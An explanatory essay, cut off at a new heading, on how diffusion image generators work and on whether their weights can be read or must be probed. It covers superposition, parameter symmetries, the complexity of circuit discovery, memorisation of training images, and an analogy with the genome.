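# What the weights of an image generator reveal, and what can be learned by probing it instead

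## How an image generator works and what its weights are

A text-to-image generator takes a written description, called the prompt, and returns a matching picture. OpenAI's users alone create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). Many of the best-known generators are diffusion models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict the noise added to images. These models make new images by removing noise step by step. Training produces a file of numbers, called the weights. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of which number multiplies what), the weights determine what the model computes and therefore what it can draw.

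A file of an image generator's weights contains hundreds of millions of decimals, none of them labelled "bicycle" or "Rembrandt". There are three views on how to find out what the generator has learned. The first is that people cannot usefully read the weights, because whatever the model has learned about bicycles is spread across numbers that it also uses for many other subjects. The second is that people can read them with the right tools. The third is that an investigator learns more from probing, which means running the model on chosen inputs and studying the outputs, than from reading the weights. A person can hold both the first and third views.

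### Training on noise

Training starts from a large collection of captioned pictures. A program picks one, mixes a random amount of noise into it and feeds the result to the network, which must predict the noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave this recipe a simple form, and Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made it work with captions. The quantity that training drives down, the loss, is the squared error of the prediction:

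$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\,t,\,c)\big\rVert^2,\qquad x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, written as a list of numbers, and $\epsilon$ is the noise, one random draw from a bell curve for each number in the image. The step $t$, a whole number from 1 to $T$, sets how much noise is added. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the noised image $x_t$ goes from almost clean to almost pure noise. $c$ is the caption in numerical form, $\theta$ is all the weights, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. The squared double bars give the sum of the squared differences between $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images, noise draws and steps.

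Ho and colleagues set $T$ to 1,000. On their schedule, the image at step 500 has 28% of its original strength, while the noise is at 96% of its full strength. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the image's strength remains.

After each batch of images, an algorithm computes for every weight whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. For the first version of Stable Diffusion, a generator with published weights, the developers repeated this step 431,000 times with 2,048 images at a time, according to the figures in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. The loss has no term for bicycles or faces, but a network can separate noise from picture only if its weights carry information about what pictures look like and what a picture with a given caption looks like. The weights acquire this information as a by-product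 of reducing the error, and nobody chooses which weights hold which information.

Stable Diffusion runs the whole noise procedure on compressed images instead of pixels. Rombach and colleagues first train a separate pair of networks, an autoencoder, to compress images and restore them. This shrinks a picture of 512 by 512 pixels from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. In the formula, $x_0$ is the compressed image.

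### From prompt to picture

The text encoder is a neural network that turns the prompt into numbers that can guide the image generator. Its output, called a text embedding, is a list of vectors, roughly one for each word or piece of a word. Stable Diffusion's developers took an already trained encoder from CLIP, an earlier system that matches captions to pictures, and left it unchanged while they trained the rest of the model.

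The embedding enters the denoising network through cross-attention layers. At such a layer, each location in the half-finished image yields a vector known as a query, and each vector of the text embedding yields a key and a value. The layer then computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the length of a query, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to one. If a location's query closely matches the key for "cat", that location takes in mostly the value for "cat". In this way, as *From Noise to Nuance* (2024) explains, the shares determine which parts of the prompt influence which regions of the picture. Researchers can display them as a map for each word. *A-STAR* (2023) gives an example with a cat and a bird, in which the map for each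 animal picks out the place where that animal appears.

To generate a picture, the program draws pure noise $x_T$, lets the network predict the noise in it, subtracts part of that prediction, and does the same again with the result. With the caption included, one step in the version of Ho and colleagues is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{x_t-b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}+\sigma_t z,\qquad b_t=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

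Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's prediction of the noise in $x_t$, given the step and the caption, and $b_t$ sets how much of it to subtract. The $\alpha_t$ are fixed numbers just below 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is their running product. The last term adds a little fresh noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, at every step except the final one.

Ho and colleagues used all 1,000 steps to generate an image. Later sampling rules cover the same range of noise levels in fewer, larger steps, and CompVis used 50 to evaluate Stable Diffusion. Some developers now tune the model itself for speed. FLUX.2 klein, a small generator from Black Forest Labs, needs only four steps, according to The Decoder's *Flux 2 small brings AI image generation and editing*.

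The same prompt gives a different picture each time because the starting noise differs. In *Generative Models of Images*, Isola (2023) compares that noise to a roll of dice that settles whatever the prompt leaves open, such as the camera angle.

### Weights and activations

Training fixes the weights. Activations are the internal numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input. Suppose a toy unit has two weights, 2 and −1, and outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. With these same weights, inputs of 3 and 1 give an activation of 5, while inputs of 0 and 4 give an activation of 0.

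Stable Diffusion v1 has about 860 million weights in its denoising network and 123 million in its text encoder, according to the developers' notes on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Generating a picture in 50 steps uses those 860 million weights 50 times. Ho and colleagues use the same weights at every noise level and supply the step number as an extra input, so the activations change from step to step because both the step number and the image change, with the image getting a little cleaner each time. A new prompt changes the keys and values in every cross-attention layer. Different starting noise changes the initial image and everything computed afterwards. The same prompt, noise and sampling rule produce the same picture, apart from rounding errors.

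The weights of a cross-attention layer are the three learned matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. Papers often call the shares in cross-attention "attention weights", but those shares are activations, since they depend on the prompt and the image.

An image generator's activations arise only when it runs, and they depend on the prompt, the random noise and the step. The weights file therefore contains no activation for "cat" that a person could look up. Any tool that reads activations needs someone to run the model first, so reading a generator and running it are less distinct than the words suggest.

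### Memorised pictures and learned concepts

An image generator can learn the concept of a car, and it can also memorise a particular photograph of one, which it then reproduces almost pixel for pixel. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish two repairs that look alike. Removing the memorised photograph should leave the model able to draw cars in general, whereas concept erasure, which edits the model so that it stops producing a chosen object or style, would leave it unable to draw any car.

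Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, turned memorisation into something measurable. They count a training image $x$ as extractable if some efficient procedure, which does not receive $x$, can get from the model an image $\hat{x}$ whose distance from $x$ is at most a threshold $\delta$. The distance is

$$\ell_2(x,\hat{x})=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2}$$

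where $i$ runs over the $d$ numbers that make up an image, on a scale where the result lies between 0 and 1. The proviso about not receiving $x$ is there for a good reason, because a procedure that already had the picture could simply hand it back. Their full definition of memorisation adds a limit $k$ on how many training images may lie that close to $x$. A model that reproduces a picture it met thousands of times is less surprising than one that reproduces a picture it met twice.

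Two examples from Nasr and colleagues show the difference between a memorised picture and a learned likeness. Given the name Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion produced a photograph at a distance of 0.031 from one in its training set. Given "A Photograph of Barack Obama", it produced a picture that was unmistakably Obama, but the four nearest training images were all more than 0.3 away. By their definition, only the first picture is memorised. They admit that their definition is strict, and that new pictures of a recognisable person can still harm that person's privacy.

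An image generator can memorise a training image verbatim, reproducing all of it almost perfectly, or as a template, reproducing only part of it, such as the background or one object. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, discovered template memorisation and traced it largely to shop pictures. For example, the same photograph of a furnished room appears many times in the training data with different carpet colours, and the model reproduces the room but varies the carpet. Comparing a generated image only with the training image that belongs to the caption can miss this, so Webster had to search the training set for the closest match and mask out the region that varies.

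### Three levels of access

With output-only access, an investigator can only submit inputs and see outputs. They can still change a prompt word by word and count what appears, or request the same thing hundreds of times. Nasr and colleagues used repeated requests to look for memorised pictures. They generated 500 images for each caption and flagged the caption if at least ten were nearly identical, since different starting noise should produce different pictures.

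*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of how outsiders should audit AI systems, defends this level of access as the minimum, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) stress its limits, since there are far too many possible inputs to cover and an investigator cannot study a content filter separately from the model behind it. Output tests therefore describe the product, which is what an auditor of the product wants, but a refusal to draw something does not show that the weights are unable to produce it.

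Gradient access is the ability to compute how the output error changes with the input. It requires running the weights, but not interpreting them. The investigator picks a target image, computes the loss given above, and adjusts the text embedding to reduce it while keeping the weights fixed. Kowalczuk and colleagues use this method to search for embeddings that make the model reproduce memorised pictures, and textual inversion uses it to learn a new "word" for an object from a few photographs. The search can find embeddings that no typed prompt would produce.

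Full access means being able to inspect and alter the weights as well as run the model. An investigator can record activations, remove chosen weights to see what the model no longer draws, or continue the training. They can also use tools such as the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which outsiders may run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. They call both gradient access and full access "white-box", and anyone who downloads a weight file gets both. But a gradient search can succeed without anyone understanding the weights, so it belongs with probing and is poor evidence that weights are readable.

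None of these levels includes the training images, and without them nobody can confirm that a suspiciously specific picture is a copy. Webster could search Stable Diffusion's training data because it is public. Midjourney is a commercial generator whose weights and training data are not public, so Webster had to try about 100 prompts by hand and compare the results with images known from elsewhere.

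### Open and closed generators in late 2026

Users of the strongest image generators now get only the outputs, not the weights. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026 and provides it through ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and a paid programming interface (Mediasat). Google has added Nano Banana 2.1 to its Google Pics app (Gangwar, 2026, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*). OpenAI models released between April and September 2026 hold the first three places on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which ranks models by blind votes.

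Anyone can download the weights of several capable models. Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.1 has 7 billion weights in its image-generating part and runs on older consumer graphics cards. On Alibaba's own benchmark it scored 60.2, against 67 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba claims new Qwen Image 2.1 AI model beats Google Nano Banana* also gives early results from AI Arena, a ranking of image generators, where the gap looks wider, at 1228 points to 1423. Ideogram 4.0 and FLUX.2 klein are downloadable too, though commercial use of Ideogram 4.0 needs a paid licence. The Decoder's *Ideogram 4.0 drops as an open-weight model with native 2K resolution* reports that only closed models from OpenAI and Google scored higher than Ideogram 4.0 on the DesignArena ranking. Alibaba does not make every version downloadable. It offers Qwen-Image-3.0 by invitation only and is unlikely to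 release the weights under an open licence, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-3.0 renders full infographic grids and readable ten-pixel text*.

Not all of these systems are pure diffusion models. GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, is a confirmed hybrid. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses "semantic tokens"* describes how a language model with 9 billion weights first lays out the picture token by token, much as a chatbot produces text, and a diffusion model with 7 billion weights then renders it. The architecture of the big closed models is less clear. Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page describes the series as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model family, but that doesn't establish how the models generate images. OpenAI charges for GPT Image 2 by the image token, which may hint at token-by-token generation, but pricing is weak evidence about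 architecture.

Closed products are also harder to probe because they may use information from outside the weights. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which runs on GPT Image 2, can reason about a request and search the web before it draws, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. If it draws an obscure building correctly, the building's shape may have come from a search result rather than the weights.

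Research on what weights hold has therefore continued to use older, open models. Kowalczuk and colleagues (2026) ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4 because they knew of no other model with a comprehensive public list of prompts that make it reproduce training images. Developers of newer models clean their data more carefully and remove duplicates, which makes memorised pictures rarer, so results from the old model may overstate how much a current one memorises.

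## The case that weights cannot usefully be read

Anyone can download and open the 860 million weights of Stable Diffusion's denoising network. On the first of the three views, they would learn almost nothing from reading them, however long they spent. The argument for this view starts with how networks store what they learn and ends with mathematical proofs about how hard it is to search a network for the parts that matter.

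### One function, many files

Take a tiny network with two inputs, a hidden layer of three units, and one output. Each hidden unit is a ReLU unit, the usual name for a unit that, like the earlier toy unit, outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative. The network multiplies each hidden activation by an outgoing weight and adds up the results. That makes nine weights in all, and here are three different sets of them:

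| Weights file | First unit (incoming → outgoing) | Second unit | Third unit | Output for inputs 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1 → 3 | 1, 1 → −1 | −1, 4 → 2 | 15 − 4 + 2 = 13 |
| Reordered | −1, 4 → 2 | 2, −1 → 3 | 1, 1 → −1 | 2 + 15 − 4 = 13 |
| Rescaled | 20, −10 → 0.3 | 1, 1 → −1 | −1, 4 → 2 | 15 − 4 + 2 = 13 |

These files give the same output for every pair of inputs, not only for 3 and 1. The reordered file lists the same units in a different order, which doesn't change their sum. Three units can be ordered in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, so there are six such files. In the rescaled file, the first unit's incoming weights are ten times as large and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large. The two changes cancel because multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its activation by the same number. This works for any positive number, so there are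 infinitely many rescaled files.

So the first number in the file could be 2, −1 or 20, and a reader learns nothing from it without the numbers around it. The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that reordering, positive rescaling and their combinations are the only sufficiently smooth (technically, "quasianalytic") rules for changing the weights that preserve the function of every ReLU network of a given design. By their count, rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden unit, so the nine weights above carry only six numbers' worth of information about the function.

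Individual networks can have more freedom than that. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still lists as open questions whether such symmetries exist in neural networks in general and how many there are.

Rescaling fails for smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, which many image generators use. But their attention layers allow even more freedom. As Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, anyone can multiply the matrix that produces the queries by any invertible matrix without changing the scores $QK^T$, provided they apply the matching correction to the matrix that produces the keys. If queries have length 64, that invertible matrix has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of them works.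 The prompt enters the picture through cross-attention, so two generators that produce identical images of a cat can have weights that look completely different in the layers where the word "cat" takes effect.

This alone does not make weights unreadable, because readers could reduce most of the duplicate files to one by agreeing on a convention, such as scaling every ReLU unit's incoming weights to length one and then sorting the units. The remaining weights are far from arbitrary. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes an earlier proof that, under certain conditions, an investigator can recover a ReLU network's weights from its function, up to order and scale.

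A convention for weights helps less with activations. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer and more units than the task needs. For each network, they measured how similar the hidden activations are for every pair of inputs, which is a common way to describe what a layer represents. Two networks that computed the same function could give almost uncorrelated results. For example, suppose the tiny network above had a fourth unit with incoming weights of 100 and 100 and an outgoing weight of zero. Its activation would dwarf the others, so any comparison of activations would mostly reflect this unit, which has no effect on the output.

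The same paper shows how this ambiguity can be removed under certain conditions. If an investigator picks, from all the equivalent networks, one with the smallest weights by a suitable measure, the similarities become unique and each feature counts in proportion to what it contributes to the function. Many developers penalise large weights during training, which pushes networks towards this choice, but the proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, and an image generator has dozens.

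### Concepts spread over shared units

Even after dealing with order and scale, a reader may not find one unit for cats and another for bicycles. The network may instead use a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many concepts. *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, describes this arrangement.

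A small example shows what this does to the weights. Let four units represent a cat by the activations (1, 1, −1, −1) and a bicycle by (1, −1, 1, −1). An output unit must learn to give 1 for things with fur and −1 for things without. The weights (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) do the job:

- cat: 0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1
- bicycle: 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = −1

The next example is a rabbit, with the pattern (1, −1, −1, 1). The current weights give 0 for it, which is no answer either way. Adding a quarter of the rabbit's pattern to the weights changes them to (0.25, 0.25, −0.75, 0.25), which give 1 for the rabbit and still give 1 for the cat and −1 for the bicycle.

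Learning about the rabbit changed all four weights and left the other two answers intact, so no single weight stores the rabbit's fur. The first weight is 0.25 because the cat contributes 0.25, the bicycle −0.25 and the rabbit 0.25. Someone who sees only the total cannot work out these contributions, because countless other combinations also add up to 0.25.

This is worse for the reader than shuffled units, because sorting cannot undo it. Someone who knew the three patterns could still multiply the weights by each one in turn and read off the three answers, since the patterns are at right angles to one another. But to learn the patterns, they would have to run the network and record its activations.

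### More features than dimensions

An image generator has to deal with far more subjects, textures and styles than any of its layers has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* how a network can represent more features, or properties of the input, than a layer has dimensions. It does this by representing features as directions that overlap, which they call superposition. A layer with four units, for example, has room for only four directions at right angles, so it can represent a fifth feature only if some directions overlap.

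Their model takes a list of features $x$, squeezes it through a smaller layer $h$, and tries to restore it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction for one feature. Multiplying $h$ by $W^T$ measures how far $h$ points in each of those directions, which gives one readout per feature. ReLU then replaces negative readouts with zero. The offset $b$ is a learned constant.

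Suppose there are three features, say "bicycle", "lighthouse" and "snow", and the layer has only two dimensions. The directions can be three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{T}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

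With $b$ at zero, an image that contains only a bicycle gives readouts of 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, which leaves the correct output of 1, 0, 0. An image with a bicycle and a lighthouse gives 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 1/2, 1/2, 0, so the network detects both objects but at half the correct strength. If all three objects are present, the arrows cancel, the readouts are all zero and the network detects none of them.

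This coding is worthwhile only if features rarely occur together. Suppose that each of the three is present in 1% of images, independently of the others. When at least one is present, it is the only one 99% of the time, and the coding makes no error. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is about 0.00015. The obvious alternative is to give two features an axis each and drop the third. This makes an error whenever the third is present, so its average error is 0.01, about 66 times as large. If each feature is instead present in half of all images, dropping a feature is better, with an error of 0.5 compared with 0.56 for the overlapping arrows.

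Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained. Each network had two dimensions in which to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions, because it could not discard the negative readouts.

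In a layer with $n$ dimensions, only $n$ directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$.

Superposition also explains why single neurons so often respond to unrelated things. The layer in the example has two neurons, one for each axis of the plane. The first neuron's activation is 1 for a bicycle and −1/2 for a lighthouse or snow. The second's is 0 for a bicycle, about 0.87 for a lighthouse and about −0.87 for snow. Neither neuron responds to only one feature, and rotating the arrows would not fix this, because two neurons are too few for each of the three features to have its own. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument in general. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a single neuron in a language model may respond to city names, date formats,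 programming code and proper names.

The weights also mix concepts. Every weight leading out of the first neuron passes on the signal for "bicycle" minus half the signal for "lighthouse" and half the signal for "snow". A later unit that copies the readout for "lighthouse" has incoming weights of −0.5 from the first neuron and 0.87 from the second. The −0.5 is a by-product of packing three arrows into a plane, but a reader who had labelled the first neuron "bicycle" would take it for a learned rule that bicycles make lighthouses less likely.

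It is less certain how much of this applies to a real image generator. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial features, and they say it is very unclear what generalises. They also point out that some neurons in real vision models have a single clear meaning, such as the neurons that respond to curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Such neurons seem rare in large language models.

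### The same weights at every noise level

A diffusion model adds another difficulty because it uses the same weights at every noise level, both to estimate a composition from almost pure noise and to clean up the last specks in a nearly finished picture.

A weight's effect depends on the activations it multiplies, so it cannot be known without the inputs. The first unit of the tiny network, for example, has incoming weights of 2 and −1 and an outgoing weight of 3. With inputs of 3 and 1, the unit is on, and raising its first weight by 0.1 raises the network's output by 0.9. With inputs of 0 and 4, the weighted sum is −4, so the unit is off and the same change does nothing.

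In an image generator, a weight's inputs change with the prompt, the starting noise and the step, so making a picture in 50 steps uses each weight under 50 sets of conditions. A small change in one weight at the first step also alters the activations at the 49 steps that follow. A description of what a weight does would need to specify which of these conditions it applies to.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because the effect of a line in an ordinary computer program also depends on the input, and people can still read programs. A programmer can understand "multiply the price by the tax rate" without knowing the price, because the program names its quantities and keeps them separate. A generator's weights file has no such names, and if its layers are in superposition, the quantities aren't separate either. Reusing the weights across steps makes them harder to read, but without superposition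 it would not make them unreadable.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

Instead of reading single weights, one can look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that together produce some behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computing this takes. One of their problems is to take a network, one input and a number $u$, and find a circuit of at most $u$ neurons that gives the same output as the whole network for that input when all the other neurons are removed.

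Trying every combination is impractical even for small networks, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 100. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

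If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the problem falls in a harder class called $\Sigma_2^p$, where even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A circuit that passes every test on a sample of inputs can still fail on others, and Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits looked right but later proved wrong.

Finding the smallest circuit is still hard when the network is shallow. No fast method can guarantee finding even a circuit that is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

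The proofs treat each neuron as a separate part and cover multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers like the tiny network above. Transformers contain such layers, so the results also bear on searches for circuits of neurons there. More importantly, the proofs are about the worst case. They show that every fast method fails on some networks, but they don't show that a trained image generator is one of those networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far points the other way.

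A program can answer some useful questions quickly. Given a set of pictures with cats and a set without, it can find every neuron whose activation exceeds a threshold for all of the first set and none of the second. It can also find a circuit that works for one input and contains at least one neuron the circuit needs. Such a circuit may include many unnecessary neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed because they solve this easier problem.

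*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) addresses the gap between a sample of inputs and all inputs. It uses software that can prove statements about a network for a whole continuous region of inputs, such as every slightly altered version of a picture. On standard vision models, its circuits were proven to agree with the full network across the region, while tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling. The method takes a lot of computing time, because its thorough search needs a number of checks that grows with the square of the number of components, and each check may itself be slow.

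Another problem, shown by an example from the same paper, is that two separate circuits can explain the same output. Six components each compute something from two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that can be 0 or 1, and the network combines their results with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of the results are 1. The network's output always equals $x_2$. The first component computes $x_2$ by itself, so it is a complete circuit. But the second component computes $x_1$ and the fourth computes $x_1$ XOR $x_2$, and those two together also give $x_2$. Both circuits are correct, neither has a part that could be removed, and they share no components. An investigator who found one could easily believe it was the only mechanism.

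Faster methods exist for less demanding questions. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method for estimating which neurons are connected to each other. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the model that it examines. This does not contradict the hardness proofs, because they concern the different task of finding the smallest sufficient circuit.

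### Missing, expensive or illegible

People who say that weights cannot be read may mean that the information is not there, that it takes too much effort to extract, or that a person cannot understand it by looking at the weights. The arguments above support these claims to very different degrees.

Together with the architecture, the weights determine every picture the model would produce for every prompt and every draw of noise, so no information about its behavior is missing. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026) note in *Finite Probes Suffice* that the weights fully specify the function, whereas a finite set of test inputs directly reveals its values only at those inputs. Reordering, rescaling and superposition change how a file encodes the function without removing any information about it.

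There is also direct evidence that a machine can read some information from weights without running the full model. In *What Linear Probes Miss*, Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026) trained a network to predict facts about other models from a single weight matrix. Their tests included LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt the generator to a new purpose, and their method did better than the previous best one. However, it only predicts labels from a fixed list and does not explain how a generator draws, for example, a hand.

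Researchers have proved part of the claim about how much computation is needed. The proofs cover the worst case for particular questions, chiefly the search for smallest circuits. Finding the smallest complete explanation of a behaviour, with a guarantee for all inputs, may be infeasible for large networks. Some other questions about a generator take far less computation. Finding out what it draws for "a bicycle in the snow" takes one run, and finding neurons that separate two sets of pictures takes one run per picture.

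The third claim, that people cannot understand weights by inspecting them, is an observation about people and their current tools, and no theorem supports it. I think it is correct for raw weights, since nobody could open Stable Diffusion's file, scroll through the decimals and tell whether the model can draw a lighthouse. But the neurons that respond to curves show that people can understand parts of a network, and tools can make more of it understandable. The sparse autoencoder is the best-known attempt at this.

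Those tools have not settled the matter either. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier of aircraft photographs and found features for recognisable parts such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings. Some features still combined different parts of the aircraft. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines. This was a small project that grew out of a bachelor's degree, and it studied a classifier, so it is weak evidence of how well the method works on image generators.

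A fair test of the third claim would be to give someone a generator's weights and any tools they wanted, forbid them to generate pictures, and ask them to predict what the model would produce for prompts they had not seen before. If they could do this reliably, the claim would be false, regardless of the proofs about smallest circuits.

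## The comparison with DNA and with memory in brains

Biologists also study systems that hold a great deal of information in a form people struggle to read. DNA shapes much of an animal's appearance, and a brain can keep a memory for decades, but nobody can see a nose in a stretch of DNA or a childhood home in a slice of brain. If weights are hard to read for the same reasons, the history of genetics and neuroscience should give some idea of which methods will work on them.

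The novelist Robin Sloan makes the comparison with DNA in a short popular piece, *How the universe stores information* (2025). He writes that mapping the human genome changed the world less than people around 2000 might have predicted, because a trait such as the shape of a nose depends on many genes that affect one another. AI developers can likewise read every value in their models and still find them very confusing. In both cases, Sloan writes, one gene or weight can do many different things in different contexts. He calls this superposition, which stretches the term. A gene with many effects is an example of distributed representation, but superposition also requires more features than dimensions.

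### Blueprint, program and recipe

In *The Genomic Code* (2024), the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and the computer scientist Nick Cheney work out the comparison in detail. They start from the fact that cats have kittens, although every kitten begins as a single cell without whiskers or a tail. That cell must contain something that directs the growth of a cat, and biologists have used several metaphors for it.

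The genome differs from a blueprint in several ways, though popular books often call it one. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to one part of the building, but DNA has no such correspondence with the body. A blueprint also leaves out how to build the thing. It fixes the result almost completely, whereas genetically identical animals raised in nearly identical conditions still turn out different.

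In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod compared the genome to a program. This fits better, because an embryo goes through a regular series of steps. However, the word "program" suggests explicit instructions that run in order and that a reader could follow one by one. Mitchell and Cheney argue that the genome contains no such instructions.

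A recipe is an even closer metaphor for the genome. A baker combines the ingredients and sets the temperature, chemistry turns them into a cake, and no two cakes are identical. The genome also relies on physics and chemistry, so it doesn't have to encode how proteins fold or how cells stick together. Mitchell and Cheney object that this metaphor is too vague to build a scientific model on, since it doesn't specify what form the information takes or how it changes through evolution.

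The objections to calling DNA a blueprint or a program also apply to an image generator's weights. No part of the weights file corresponds to the front wheel of a bicycle. The generator includes an ordinary program, the code that carries out the multiplications, but that code is the same whether the weights are trained or random.

### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome encodes a generative model of the organism, and they compare this model to a variational autoencoder. Like the autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers called latent variables, and a decoder, which reconstructs the image from them. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives a range of likely values for each latent variable and the decoder uses values drawn at random from those ranges, so a model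 trained on pictures of horses can produce new pictures of horses.

| Part of the autoencoder | Counterpart in living things |
|---|---|
| Encoder | Evolution, which over many generations favours DNA that builds successful animals |
| Latent variables | The DNA sequence |
| Decoder | The cells of the growing embryo |
| Random draws | Molecular noise while the embryo develops |

The genome has to be a compressed description of the body, because it doesn't hold enough information to specify the number, position and type of every cell.

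Biologists worked out the genetic code in the 1960s, so they can read a gene and know which protein a cell will make from it. But they cannot tell from this how the protein affects the shape of the body. Some proteins bind to the DNA near other genes and make those genes more or less active. In the bacterium *E. coli*, for example, a group of genes switches on only when lactose is present and glucose is absent. Most genes change their activity by degrees instead of switching on or off, and an embryo reuses the same proteins in different combinations in different places, so biologists cannot assign each protein to one tissue.

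A weight is readable in the same limited sense. Anyone who knows the architecture can tell which activation a weight multiplies, but not how that affects a picture of a bicycle.

Mitchell and Cheney illustrate the genome's indirect effects with a drawing that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys represents a cell, and each valley leads to a type of cell, such as muscle or nerve. The landscape is a sheet of canvas held in shape from below by ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes. Each peg pulls on many spots of the canvas, and its pull combines with that of many other pegs at each spot. Moving one peg therefore changes the whole landscape a little, and no peg shapes only one valley.

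The genome does not correspond neatly to a weights file, however. Mitchell and Cheney describe the genes as a network and use "weights" for the strengths with which gene products bind to one another and to DNA, but they match the DNA sequence itself to the latent variables. In a neural network, latent variables are activations, which change with every picture, while the weights do not. A genome resembles latent variables because it is a compact description that something else has to expand, but it also resembles weights because it is the lasting product of a long process of trial and correction. Mitchell and Cheney say they do not think the genome is an autoencoder, only that the two share some abstract principles.

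### Thousands of variants for one trait

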